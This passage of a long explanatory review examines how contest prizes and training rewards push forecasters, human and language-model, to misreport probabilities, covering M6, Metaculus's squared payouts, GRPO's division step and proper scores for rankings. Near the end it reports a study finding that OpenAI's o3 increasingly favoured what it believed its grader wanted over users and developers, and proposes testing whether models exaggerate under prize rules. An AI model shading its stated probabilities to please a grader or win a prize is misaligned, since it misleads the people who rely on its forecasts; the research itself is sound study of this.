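In Staněk's simulations, the strategy with the best average score was the least likely to win, and the most likely winner was the strategy with the worst average score. When Staněk replaced the simulated data with resampled returns and portfolios from the real contest, that strategy had a 5.9% chance of first place, compared with 0.6% for a typical team. It also finished near the bottom unusually often.

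The real results show the same pattern. Over the full year, 10.8% of the teams with an above-median share of short positions finished in the top ten, compared with 1.3% of the rest. The journal version, *M6 investment challenge* (Staněk, 2025), describes such teams as more than eight times as likely to get a top rank. They took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year, and were also overrepresented at the bottom. The pattern also appeared in the last quarter, when a portfolio with equal long positions in everything made money, so a falling market does not explain it.

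This is good evidence that being different helped teams reach the top, but it doesn't show why they took short positions. Some may have expected prices to fall, and others may have used the same mix of long and short positions as many hedge funds. Staněk also found that the spread of scores was consistent with every team having the same expected score, although one year is a short time to detect skill.

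*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) compared the teams with randomly chosen portfolios. Random portfolios that mixed long and short positions could get scores extreme enough to win, but those with only long or only short positions could not. Schneider and colleagues think a short contest may encourage more risk than professional investors would take, because the reward for winning is much greater than the penalty for losing. They do not claim that all the teams took such risks.

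### Why Metaculus squares its scores

Metaculus pays a larger share of its entrants than Kaggle or M6, so its incentives to forecast dishonestly are weaker and harder to judge. Since March 2024, it has divided the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's summed Peer scores. A Peer score measures a forecaster against the average of the others on a question. The Peer scores on each question add up to zero, and a forecaster gets zero for any question they skip.

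*New Tournament Scoring*, by Sylvain, explains why Metaculus chose to base prizes on the square of each forecaster's total score. Metaculus also considered an exponential formula and prizes proportional to the total. Proportional prizes would have stayed linear in the score, but on past tournaments they spread the money too thinly, and Metaculus wanted to reward its best forecasters more. Squaring gave an average of 21% of the pool to the best forecaster and 73% to the top ten, compared with 41% and 61% under the old system. A forecaster who joins halfway through, and so earns half the total, still gets a quarter of the prize. Easy questions on which everyone agrees don't affect the prizes, because everyone's Peer score on them is zero.

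Squaring a forecaster's total rewards risk, which Sylvain's post doesn't discuss. A guaranteed total of 10 squares to 100. An even chance of 0 or 20 has the same average total, but its average square is 200. The expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance, so a forecaster can benefit from accepting a slightly lower mean in return for a larger variance.

A forecaster who exaggerates makes this trade. Suppose the forecaster and all their rivals believe an event has an 80% chance, and the rivals report 80%. An honest report earns a Peer score of zero. A report of 90% earns about 12 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't, so it loses 4.4 points on average. The table shows how exaggerating affects the expected square of the forecaster's total. A negative total counts as zero because it wins no prize, and the figures assume that the forecaster's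 actions barely change the rivals' totals.

| Total from other questions | Expected square after reporting 80% | Expected square after reporting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | **3,053** |
| 100 | 10,000 | **10,184** |
| 600 | **360,000** | 355,744 |

Exaggerating to 90% makes money for a forecaster whose other questions bring in less than about 120 points, and loses money for one with more. In one of Sylvain's examples, a good forecaster averages 20 points a question and has 600 points after 30 questions. This person would earn more by being honest, which supports Metaculus's description of the method as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

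Adding questions to a tournament discourages gambling only among forecasters who expect to gain points on them. The average Peer score is zero by definition, so many entrants in any tournament will have totals near or below zero, and they have reason to gamble however long the tournament lasts. They win little of the prize money, but their forecasts still count towards the community prediction, which is a median of everyone's forecasts. Extra questions also do less to discourage gambling when they are correlated, because one event can decide many of them at once. Metaculus sometimes gives correlated questions less weight.

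The minimum prize creates a smaller incentive to take risks. In tournaments that end after 1 June 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below $50 and gives the money to forecasters with higher scores, to limit administrative costs. The earlier minimum was $10. A forecaster on course for $45 will get nothing, and so loses no prize money by taking a risk that might add the few points needed to reach $50.

### Older complaints about forecasting sites

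Before Metaculus adopted the squared payout, Sempere and Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that its tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities to reach the few places that earned money. They simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions, each asking for a distribution over a range of numbers. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly. Shifting and widening its forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and changing the spread on two questions raised it to 17.3%.

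Each figure comes from 5,000 simulations and has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The gain over honesty is therefore probably real, but the difference between changing one question and two may be chance. The figures are also probably slightly too high, because they are the best results from many distortions that Sempere and Lawsen tried. With more than about ten questions, distorting one of them helped much less. Sempere and Lawsen agree with Metaculus on this, but neither the simulation nor the complaint covers the current prize rule.

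Good Judgment Open and other sites that used the same software had a larger fault. They averaged a forecaster's Brier penalty over the days a question was open, so if a question ended early, the average covered only the days until then. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question ends with a "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole penalty. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only 2/52 of the penalty. For a first report of p, the expected penalty from those two weeks is therefore 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p², which is lowest at p = 74%, even though the event has only a 10% chance of happening.

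When a question can end early, averaging a forecaster's score over only the days it was open divides the score by a number that depends on the outcome, as AUC and NDCG do. Metaculus avoids this by always averaging over the full planned period and scoring the days after an early end as zero.

Forecasts on at least one real question fit this incentive. Sempere and Lawsen report that on Good Judgment Open, the consensus probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 was too high at the start. They do not think forecasters did this consciously. People may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts did well. One question is weak evidence, since a crowd can overestimate the chance of a resignation for many other reasons.

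On CSET-Foretell, a similar site, a forecaster ranked in the top 1% was more explicit. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company within about four years. In a rare admission, the forecaster commented that "if this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points", and that a negative answer would come so late that they would probably no longer care about their score. Sempere and Lawsen treat this as a case of someone who had stopped reporting true probabilities.

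Competition can also make forecasters share less information. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had written fewer comments over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, because sharing information helped their rivals. Eight of the site's top ten forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. Keeping quiet leaves other forecasters with less information, though it is not dishonest forecasting.

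### Contests for AI bots

Metaculus also runs contests for bots, programs that use AI models to forecast without human help. The series began in July 2024, with $30,000 in prizes each quarter. A bot's maker writes the code that turns the model's answer into the submitted probability, and could exaggerate that probability with a single line. Many makers presumably know the prize rule, and those who expect a low total have the same reason to gamble as human entrants.

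There is no published evidence that makers of forecasting bots instruct them to exaggerate. A bot's overconfident forecasts would not be enough to show this, because a model can be overconfident without any such instruction. Comparing the probability that the model first produced with the one that the bot submitted would be more informative. A bot can record both, but researchers can rarely get both from people. Even then, a shift toward 0% or 100% could be an honest correction if the model's past forecasts had been too cautious.

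### Misreports in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can tell participants the true probability and so know what an honest report would be. The economists David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson did this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). They studied the binarized scoring rule, which uses a quadratic score like Brier's to set a participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. An honest report maximizes that chance, whether or not the participant likes risk.

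Participants learned the odds that a computer would select each of two urns, then reported the chance that it had selected one of them. When the experimenters explained the payoffs in full, more than 40% of the reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. The false reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true odds were. Participants were more honest when the experimenters withheld the details of the payoffs. In a separate test, participants chose directly among the gambles that the rule offers, and most did not pick the one that is best in theory.

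So a proper score does not guarantee honest reports, even without rivals. The errors were also the opposite of the exaggeration that rank prizes encourage. Many contest entrants build statistical models, so they may understand scores better than laboratory participants do. But if some make the same mistake, it would partly hide any exaggeration in their forecasts.

### Unseen beliefs and selected winners

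Outside the laboratory, nobody can compare a forecast with the belief behind it, so deliberate exaggeration looks the same as overconfidence. Even a forecast of 100% does not prove deliberate exaggeration, although few people can honestly be certain about a basketball game.

Accounts by contestants overrepresent winners, because winners are more likely to publish their methods and journalists are more likely to interview them. Firke's three planned bets had about a 10% chance of all succeeding. If 100 contestants each made a different set of bets with that chance, about ten would succeed, and a reader who heard only from those ten would think that betting worked very well. M6 avoids this problem because Staněk had the portfolios of losing teams as well as winning ones, but the portfolios don't include explanations of what the teams intended.

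Kaggle allowed each contestant two entries, and comparing them can partly show what contestants believed. In 2014, 185 of the 243 entrants submitted two. Where the entries differ only in a few games set to 0% or 100%, as Firke intended, the one without those changes probably shows what the contestant believed. Most pairs would be harder to interpret. The 2014 winners, for example, combined the same two models in different proportions, and their two entries gave probabilities within ten percentage points of each other for 78% of the games.

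## Training experiments with language-model forecasters

Unlike a contest organiser, a developer can train the same forecasting model twice on the same questions and change only the reward. Researchers have recently made several such comparisons. Most used group-relative training, which rewards each of a model's answers relative to its other answers to the same question. The most common version, GRPO, includes a step that makes even a strictly proper score reward exaggeration.

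### Group-relative training step by step

GRPO stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For a forecasting question whose outcome the developer already knows, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A scoring rule gives each probability a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
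4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. The outcome is the answer's "advantage".
5. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Subtracting the group's mean score is harmless for almost the same reason that Metaculus's Peer score is. The only difference is that the mean includes the answer's own score, which shrinks every advantage by the same factor (to three quarters of its size in a group of four) and so doesn't change which report is best.

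This procedure rewards a forecast for how it compares with the others in its group, so a very good forecast has an advantage of zero if all the others are equally good. Unlike a rank, the advantage also depends on how much better or worse the forecast scores. Suppose the model gives forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for an event that happens, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. The 80% forecast comes second, and its advantage is about half that of the 90% forecast.

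Groups of two are the exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then preserves only which answer scored higher. The better answer gets the same advantage whether it wins by a little or a lot, so training becomes a winner-take-all contest between two forecasts.

The table follows the group of four through the calculation, for a question on which the best estimate is 80%.

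| Forecast | Score minus mean, if yes | Score minus mean, if no | Expected value before dividing | Expected value after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | **+0.015** | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | **+0.64** |

Before the division, training favours the honest forecast of 80%. After it, training favours 90%.

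### Why the division spoils a proper score

The scores in this group have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the answer is yes and 0.168 if it is no. Dividing by these standard deviations magnifies the yes scores about three times as much as the no scores, so training weights the two outcomes as if yes were more likely than it is.

Let p be the chance of yes, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the spreads of the scores if the answer is yes or no. In a large group, the expected advantage of a report q is approximately

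p × (score of q if yes − mean if yes)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (score of q if no − mean if no)/σ₀.

The means don't depend on q, so they don't affect which report is best. As with AUC, dividing by a number that depends on the outcome has the same effect as changing the forecaster's belief. If the spreads are held fixed, the best report is (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

Suppose the best estimate is 80% and the spreads are 0.1 if yes and 0.3 if no. The weights are 0.8/0.1 = 8 and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, so the rewarded report is 8/8.67, or about 92%.

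The spreads change as the model changes, which makes the problem worse. Suppose training has brought all the forecasts close to 80%. Under the Brier score, raising a report by one percentage point then gains about 0.004 if the answer is yes and loses about 0.016 if it is no. This difference stops an honest forecaster from going higher. But it also makes the spread of the scores four times as large if the answer is no, so dividing by the spread cancels the difference. After the division, a small increase gains as much if the answer is yes as it loses if the answer is no, so it raises the average result whenever yes is more likely than no.

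This is the same incentive as under the simple rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. The argument holds whatever the group's current forecasts are, so the forecasts should keep rising until they reach 100%. It also holds for the log score and any other smooth, strictly proper score for a yes/no question.

### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested GRPO with and without the division by the group's spread, using the log score as the reward. They also tested PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't include this step.

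The first test used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a yes. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and picked a whole percentage from 1% to 99% for each category. With the division, it ended up choosing 99% for every category with a chance above one half and 1% for every category below. The other three methods produced accurate probabilities.

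In the second test, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on data from real biology experiments. The model had to give the probability that suppressing a given gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. They evaluated it on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training.

They measured calibration by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with how often the answer was yes. The average gap is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

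| Method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | **0.002** | **0.036** | 68% |
| RLOO | **0.002** | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The results for the simulated questions match the theory almost exactly. If hidden chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they are on average 25 points from whichever of 0% or 100% is nearer, so a forecaster who always says 1% or 99% should have a calibration error of about 0.24.

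The division hardly affected accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

The figure of 0.292 describes a GRPO model from late in training rather than the best model GRPO can produce. For the other methods, Bereket and Leskovec chose the version of the model with the best score on separate validation questions. For GRPO they used a version from the same late stage, although its validation score had started to fall early in training. Stopping when the score began to fall would have produced a less overconfident model.

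### News questions with several possible outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to questions with more than two outcomes. It proves that subtracting the mean preserves the direction in which a proper score pushes the forecasts, for any group size. In very large groups, dividing by the spread changes the rewarded report unless the spread is the same under every outcome. The rule for finding the rewarded report is the same as for yes/no questions.

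With several outcomes, dividing by the spread doesn't always produce overconfidence. Suppose a model gives lab A a 50% chance of leading a leaderboard, B 30% and C 20%, and the spreads are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewarded report is then about 32% for A, 29% for B and 39% for C, so the least likely leader, C, becomes the favourite. Ye and colleagues show that the division sharpens a forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, but otherwise it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

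Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, which searched an archive of news articles before giving its probabilities. The training questions came from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket. The test covered 230 later events, most of them with more than two possible outcomes. They ran the training with and without the division, once with a Brier reward and once with a log reward.

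| Reward | Division | Brier penalty | Log score | Invalid forecasts (of 3,188) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | **0.673** | **−1.515** | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | **0.687** | **−1.542** | 13 |

With several outcomes, the Brier penalty can be as high as 2. The untrained model's penalty was 0.731 in the paper's main evaluation, which suggests that training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training.

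Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from invalid outputs, which received the worst possible penalty. Without them, the penalties would be about 0.71 and 0.67, which roughly halves the gap. Under the log reward, the gap was just as large, but invalid outputs were rare in both runs, so almost all of that gap comes from the probabilities.

With both rewards, the division made the forecasts too sharp, and the accuracy of the top choice did not differ significantly. The theorem doesn't quite cover this experiment, because it assumes that all the answers in a group rest on the same evidence, but the model could find different articles each time it searched.

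Ye and colleagues left out the division in their main training runs. Their best model had a Brier penalty of 0.626. To find out why it had improved, they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. Using articles found by the trained model lowered either model's penalty by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

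Overconfidence after training can have causes other than the division. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that any training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, and suggests stopping early. One likely reason is that a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can memorize their answers, which makes certainty the best report for those questions. The comparisons with and without the division avoid this ambiguity because both runs use the same questions the same number of times.

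### Differences between proper scores

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, so in theory it shouldn't matter which one a developer uses. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five strictly proper scores. They used 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and left out the division to preserve the scores' incentives.

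Three of the rewards were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of probabilities. The other two rewards were beta scores, which can give more weight to errors in a chosen range of probabilities. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 50%. The table shows the results on 965 new questions.

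| Reward | Brier penalty | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **−0.513** | **0.043** | 0.741 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | −0.519 | 0.057 | **0.751** |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained model | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, but Beta(8,8) left the calibration error almost as high as before training, probably because it barely penalizes errors far from 50%. For a question with a 5% chance of a yes, reporting 15% instead of 5% raises the expected penalty by 0.01 under the Brier score but by only about 0.00005 under Beta(8,8). Fewer than 30% of the questions had the answer yes, so low probabilities were often the right ones, and Beta(8,8) gave little incentive to report them accurately.

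The choice between the log and Brier scores mattered less. When Turtel and colleagues repeated those two runs with three different random seeds, the order reversed, and the log reward gave the lower average Brier penalty (0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier reward). The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, so random variation between training runs mattered about as much as the choice of score.

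A statistical model of the errors did show a consistent difference. Forecasts from models trained with the Brier reward contained more information about the outcomes, while those from models trained with the log reward had less bias and less random noise. These differences don't contradict the theory, which identifies the best report but doesn't predict how close a model will get to it in 200 steps of training.

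### Improper and ranking-based rewards

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) compared proper rewards with improper ones. The forecaster was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that acted as an agent in text-based games and a simulated online shop. At each step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

For the shop, Hathidara trained the model on recorded attempts, using six different rewards for the stated confidence. Hathidara then judged the results by AUC, comparing steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones.

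| Reward for confidence | Type | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Proper | **0.882** | 0.837–0.921 |
| Brier | Proper | 0.864 | 0.822–0.903 |
| Ranking | Rewards order | 0.845 | 0.791–0.894 |
| Absolute error | Improper | 0.839 | 0.788–0.887 |
| Log | Proper | 0.828 | 0.770–0.880 |
| Decision | Rewards being on the right side of 50% | 0.820 | 0.773–0.863 |
| None | – | 0.559 | 0.479–0.636 |

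The six rewards are statistically indistinguishable on AUC, which depends only on the order of the reports. The comparison therefore shows that an improper reward can teach a model to tell likely successes from likely failures, but not that the stated probabilities are honest. This result doesn't contradict the theory that absolute error should push every report to 0% or 100%.

The ranking reward is higher when the stated confidence in a successful attempt is well above the recent average for failures, or when the stated confidence in a failed attempt is well below the recent average for successes. It does not require attempts with a stated confidence of 80% to succeed 80% of the time. After training with this reward, attempts with a stated confidence of 80% or more had an average confidence of 86%, but only 33% of them succeeded.

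This overconfidence was present before training, when attempts with a stated confidence of at least 80% succeeded 31% of the time. The ranking reward failed to correct it. On a separate set of shop attempts, though, the same reward reduced the calibration error from 0.45 to 0.19. Only about 7% of the steps in that set belonged to successful attempts, so a model could have improved its calibration a great deal just by lowering its confidence everywhere.

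Hathidara's training of live agents in a household game provides a clearer test of the theory. One version of the reward combined the Brier score with a small bonus for reports near 50%, meant to keep the model away from the ends of the scale. The bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) for a reported confidence c. This makes the total reward improper. If the chance of success is p, the report with the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2)/1.4.

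About 6% of the steps in this game belonged to successful attempts, so the formula predicts an average report of about 18%. After training, the model's average was 16%. Another version replaced this bonus with one for reports that differed from the group's average, which gives the model no reason to raise its average report, and its average was 8.5%. Hathidara ran each version only once, but the reports moved in the predicted direction and by about the predicted amount.

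### Rank prizes and deliberate strategy

A search of research preprints found no experiment that trains language-model forecasters with a rank prize. The closest is the work on groups of two in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which studies rewards that depend on the other answers in a group, such as a bonus for diverse answers. The paper calculates how the division should change the mix of answers that training settles on. In models with nine billion parameters, the results were within 0.01 of the calculated values. This supports using such calculations to predict the results of training, but the task was not forecasting.

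Developers may still have an incentive to train models that gamble, because forecasting leaderboards rank models against each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with a long series of coin flips. A hidden event makes every coin land heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both cases are equally likely. A calibrated forecaster says 50% for every flip. One rival always says 67% and another always says 33%. With enough flips, one of the rivals will almost certainly get a better log score than the calibrated forecaster, whichever way the hidden event turned out. Someone who enters several models could therefore have each one bet on a different possible future.

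The four training studies examine how a model responds to rewards in training, not whether a model that reads a contest's rules will choose its forecast to suit them. No model in these studies was told that it would be ranked against others. Ye and colleagues mentioned a proper scoring rule in their instructions to their model and warned that both overconfidence and "reflexive hedging" would lower its score.

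Some evidence suggests that models could respond to a prize rule they read about. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that during a training run without safety training, OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with what it had been led to believe its grader wanted over what users or developers wanted.

An experimenter could test this directly, at little expense, by giving one model the same questions and evidence under two sets of instructions, one promising payment in proportion to the Brier score and the other a single prize for the best total. If the model reported 80% under the first and 95% under the second, that would be evidence that it was responding to the prize. The experimenter would need to reword each set of instructions several times without changing the reward, because a model's forecasts can shift with the wording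 alone. People who enter bots in forecasting contests could run the same test on their own bots.

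## Proper scoring rules for probabilistic ranking forecasts

An order forecast can't express uncertainty, so an organiser who wants to measure it has to ask for probabilities. For a ranking of labs, the forecaster can give the chance of every complete order, the chance, for each pair of labs, that one finishes ahead of the other, or the chance that each lab finishes in each place. Strictly proper scoring rules exist for all three kinds of report.

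| Report | Numbers for three labs | Numbers for ten labs | Strictly proper score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 6 | 3,628,800 | Log or Brier | Nothing |
| Every pair | 3 | 45 | Brier, added over pairs | The chance of each place |
| Place table | 9 | 100 | RPS, added over labs | Which lab is likely to beat which |

### Probabilities for whole orders

We can apply the ordinary log score to rankings by treating each possible order as a separate outcome. Someone who believes A-B-C has a 60% chance and B-C-A a 40% chance has an expected log score of −0.67 if they report those probabilities, and a lower expected score if they report any others.

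Ten labs can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, too many for a forecaster to assign probabilities one by one. Forecasters usually calculate the probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which needs only one positive number for each lab, called its strength. A lab's chance of coming first is its share of the total strength. After the winner is removed, each remaining lab's chance of coming second is its share of the remaining strength, and so on for later places. If A, B and C have strengths of 50, 30 and 20, A has a 50% chance of coming first and B then has a 60% chance of beating C, so the order A-B-C has a 30% chance.

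The model can't represent every belief. The 60/40 forecaster thinks A will finish first or last but never second, and no set of strengths produces that pattern. If the organiser accepts only strengths, the report with the best expected log score is about 32 for A, 53 for B and 15 for C. This gives A-B-C a 25% chance and B-C-A 16%. The most likely order, at 37%, is B-A-C, which the forecaster has ruled out. The expected score falls from −0.67 to −1.54, not much better than the −1.79 for giving all six orders an equal chance.

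A forecaster could avoid this by submitting a weighted mixture of two Plackett-Luce models, one for each scenario. The organiser would not gain any new proper scores by assuming that each forecaster's beliefs fit a single model, because Frongillo and Kash (2012) prove in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that any score that is proper for a family of distributions can be extended to one that is proper for all mixtures of them.

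Forecasters can also keep a report short by giving probabilities for only the few most likely outcomes. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) builds scores for such lists from proper scores that treat all outcomes alike, such as the Brier and log scores. Short lists work well when a few rankings have most of the probability, which is unlikely with ten closely matched labs.

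### Probabilities for pairs

Whether A finishes ahead of B is a yes/no question, so the organiser can apply the Brier score to each pair and add up the penalties. The total is strictly proper for the pairwise probabilities even though the pairs are related, because the expected total is the sum of the expected penalties.

The 60/40 forecaster gives A a 60% chance of beating B, A a 60% chance of beating C, and B a 100% chance of beating C. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.24 + 0, or 0.48. Claiming certainty that the order will be A-B-C raises the expected penalty to 0.80. This is also the expected Kendall distance of A-B-C, because the penalty equals the Kendall distance when every reported probability is 0% or 100%.

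Forecasters can submit pairwise probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose someone gives A a 90% chance of beating B, B a 90% chance of beating C and C a 90% chance of beating A. At most two of these can happen, so consistent probabilities can't add up to more than 200%. Lowering each to 67% reduces the total Brier penalty whatever the final order, from 0.83 to 0.67 if two of them happen and from 1.63 to 1.00 if only one does. The Brier score therefore discourages contradictions, and the organiser doesn't have to reject such reports.

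Pairwise probabilities don't determine each competitor's chance of finishing in each place. If A-B-C and C-B-A each have a 50% chance, each competitor has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, and B is certain to finish second. If all six orders are equally likely, the pairwise probabilities are also 50%, but B has only a one-third chance of finishing second.

### Place tables and the ranked probability score

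A place table gives those chances directly. To score one lab's entries, we first turn them into cumulative probabilities. Let F₁ be the reported chance that the lab finishes first, F₂ the chance that it finishes in the top two, and so on. Let O₁, O₂ and the rest be 1 if the lab does so and 0 if it doesn't. The ranked probability score, or RPS, is the penalty

(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + …

The sum stops one place before the last, since every lab is certain to finish last or better. Each term is a Brier penalty for a yes/no question, such as whether the lab finishes in the top two, so the sum is strictly proper. With only two possible outcomes, the sum has a single term and the RPS is the Brier score. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (Guan and Tung, 2026) uses this two-outcome form for video games that end in a win or a loss.

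Under the 60/40 belief, A has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of finishing third, so F₁ and F₂ are both 0.6.

| Report for lab A | Penalty if A is first | Penalty if A is third | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% first, 40% third (honest) | 0.32 | 0.72 | **0.48** |
| Certain to be first | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Certain to be second | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Claiming certainty of second place was the best strategy under the near-miss score, but it is the worst of the three reports under the RPS. The RPS still gives credit for nearness, so that report gets a penalty of 1 instead of 2 when it is one place out, but the credit is never large enough to make the false report worthwhile.

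A place table doesn't show which lab is likely to beat which. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, where A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each have a one-third chance, every lab has a one-third chance of every place and A has a two-thirds chance of beating B. If A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C each have a one-third chance, the place table is the same, but A has only a one-third chance of beating B. The chances for the other two pairs are also reversed. An organiser who needs both kinds of information can ask for both reports and add the two penalties. The total is still strictly proper.

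### The Tournament Rank Probability Score

M6 scored its forecasts of asset ranks with the RPS. Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating One-Shot Tournament Predictions*, extended it to whole sports tournaments. With T teams and R possible places, their Tournament Rank Probability Score, or TRPS, is

TRPS = 1/(T(R − 1)) × the sum of (F − O)² over all teams and all places except the last.

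For the 60/40 belief, the honest table has expected penalties of 0.48 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.24 for C. These add up to 0.96, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives an expected TRPS of 0.16. A table that is certain of A-B-C has an expected TRPS of 0.27. If a table contains only certainties, the sum before dividing is the Spearman footrule, so the TRPS can also be used to compare order forecasts directly with probability forecasts.

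Many tournaments don't rank every team. The 2018 football World Cup had 32 teams but only seven distinct results: first, second, third, fourth, 5th–8th, 9th–16th and 17th–32nd. Ekstrøm and colleagues treat each group as a single place and require its entries to add up to the number of teams in the group. An organiser can give some cut-offs more weight than others. If all the weight is on the first cut-off, only the chances of winning count. The score is then proper but no longer strictly proper for the table, because a forecaster can write anything about the lower places without losing points.

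Ekstrøm and colleagues tested the score on five forecasts of that World Cup. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecast | TRPS | Weighted TRPS | Weighted log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model based on bookmakers' odds | **0.086** | **0.153** | 0.367 |
| Random forest | 0.089 | 0.157 | **0.365** |
| Random forest, revised after the tournament | 0.090 | 0.159 | 0.371 |
| Model based on Elo ratings | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.421 |
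| Equal chances for every team | 0.120 | 0.214 | 0.455 |

The log penalty reverses the top two because the odds-based model put high probabilities on Germany, Brazil and Spain, which all did worse than expected. With one tournament and a gap of 0.003, neither order is strong evidence of which one forecasts better.

The weighted log penalty, which the contest had announced in advance, has a hidden fault. Each team's penalty was multiplied by a weight that depended on where the team finished, from 1 for the winner down to 1/16 for teams that went out in the group stage. Like AUC's divisor, such a weight can reward misreporting. If a team had a 10% chance of winning the Cup and a 90% chance of going out in the group stage, a forecaster scored on that team alone would do best to report a 64% chance of winning. The contest avoided this problem by requiring the 32 chances of winning to add up to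 100%. When the whole table is honest, a small increase in any team's chance of winning brings the same expected gain, so shifting probability from one team to another gains nothing. The TRPS weights are attached to the cut-offs and don't depend on the outcome, so that score is proper even for one team at a time.

Ekstrøm and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of each of several kinds of tournament. In knockouts between 16 fairly even teams, the true probabilities had an average TRPS of 0.111, and a forecast that gave every team equal chances had 0.15. A forecast that put the teams in the correct order of strength, but with complete certainty, had 0.188, which was worse than using no knowledge of the teams at all. The true probabilities beat equal chances in 92% of these tournaments and in 85% of knockouts with only eight teams, so a single tournament can easily favour the worse forecaster.

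*The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021) later used the TRPS to compare three ways of predicting the final table of a football season that stops early, a problem much like forecasting a lab leaderboard.

### Is credit for nearness a good thing?

Football researchers disagree about whether a forecast deserves credit for giving probability to outcomes close to the actual result. The ranked probability score (RPS), which gives such credit, became popular for football largely because of Constantinou and Fenton's *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*, which treats home win, draw and away win as an ordered scale because a team that leads by one goal is one goal from a draw and two from defeat.

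| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log score | Brier penalty | RPS (halved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 45% | 5% | −0.69 | 0.455 | **0.126** |
| Second | 55% | 10% | 35% | **−0.60** | **0.335** | 0.163 |

Constantinou and Fenton prefer the first forecast because it would have helped a gambler betting that the home team would not lose. Of the scores they compared, only the RPS gave the better score to the forecast they preferred in all five of their examples.

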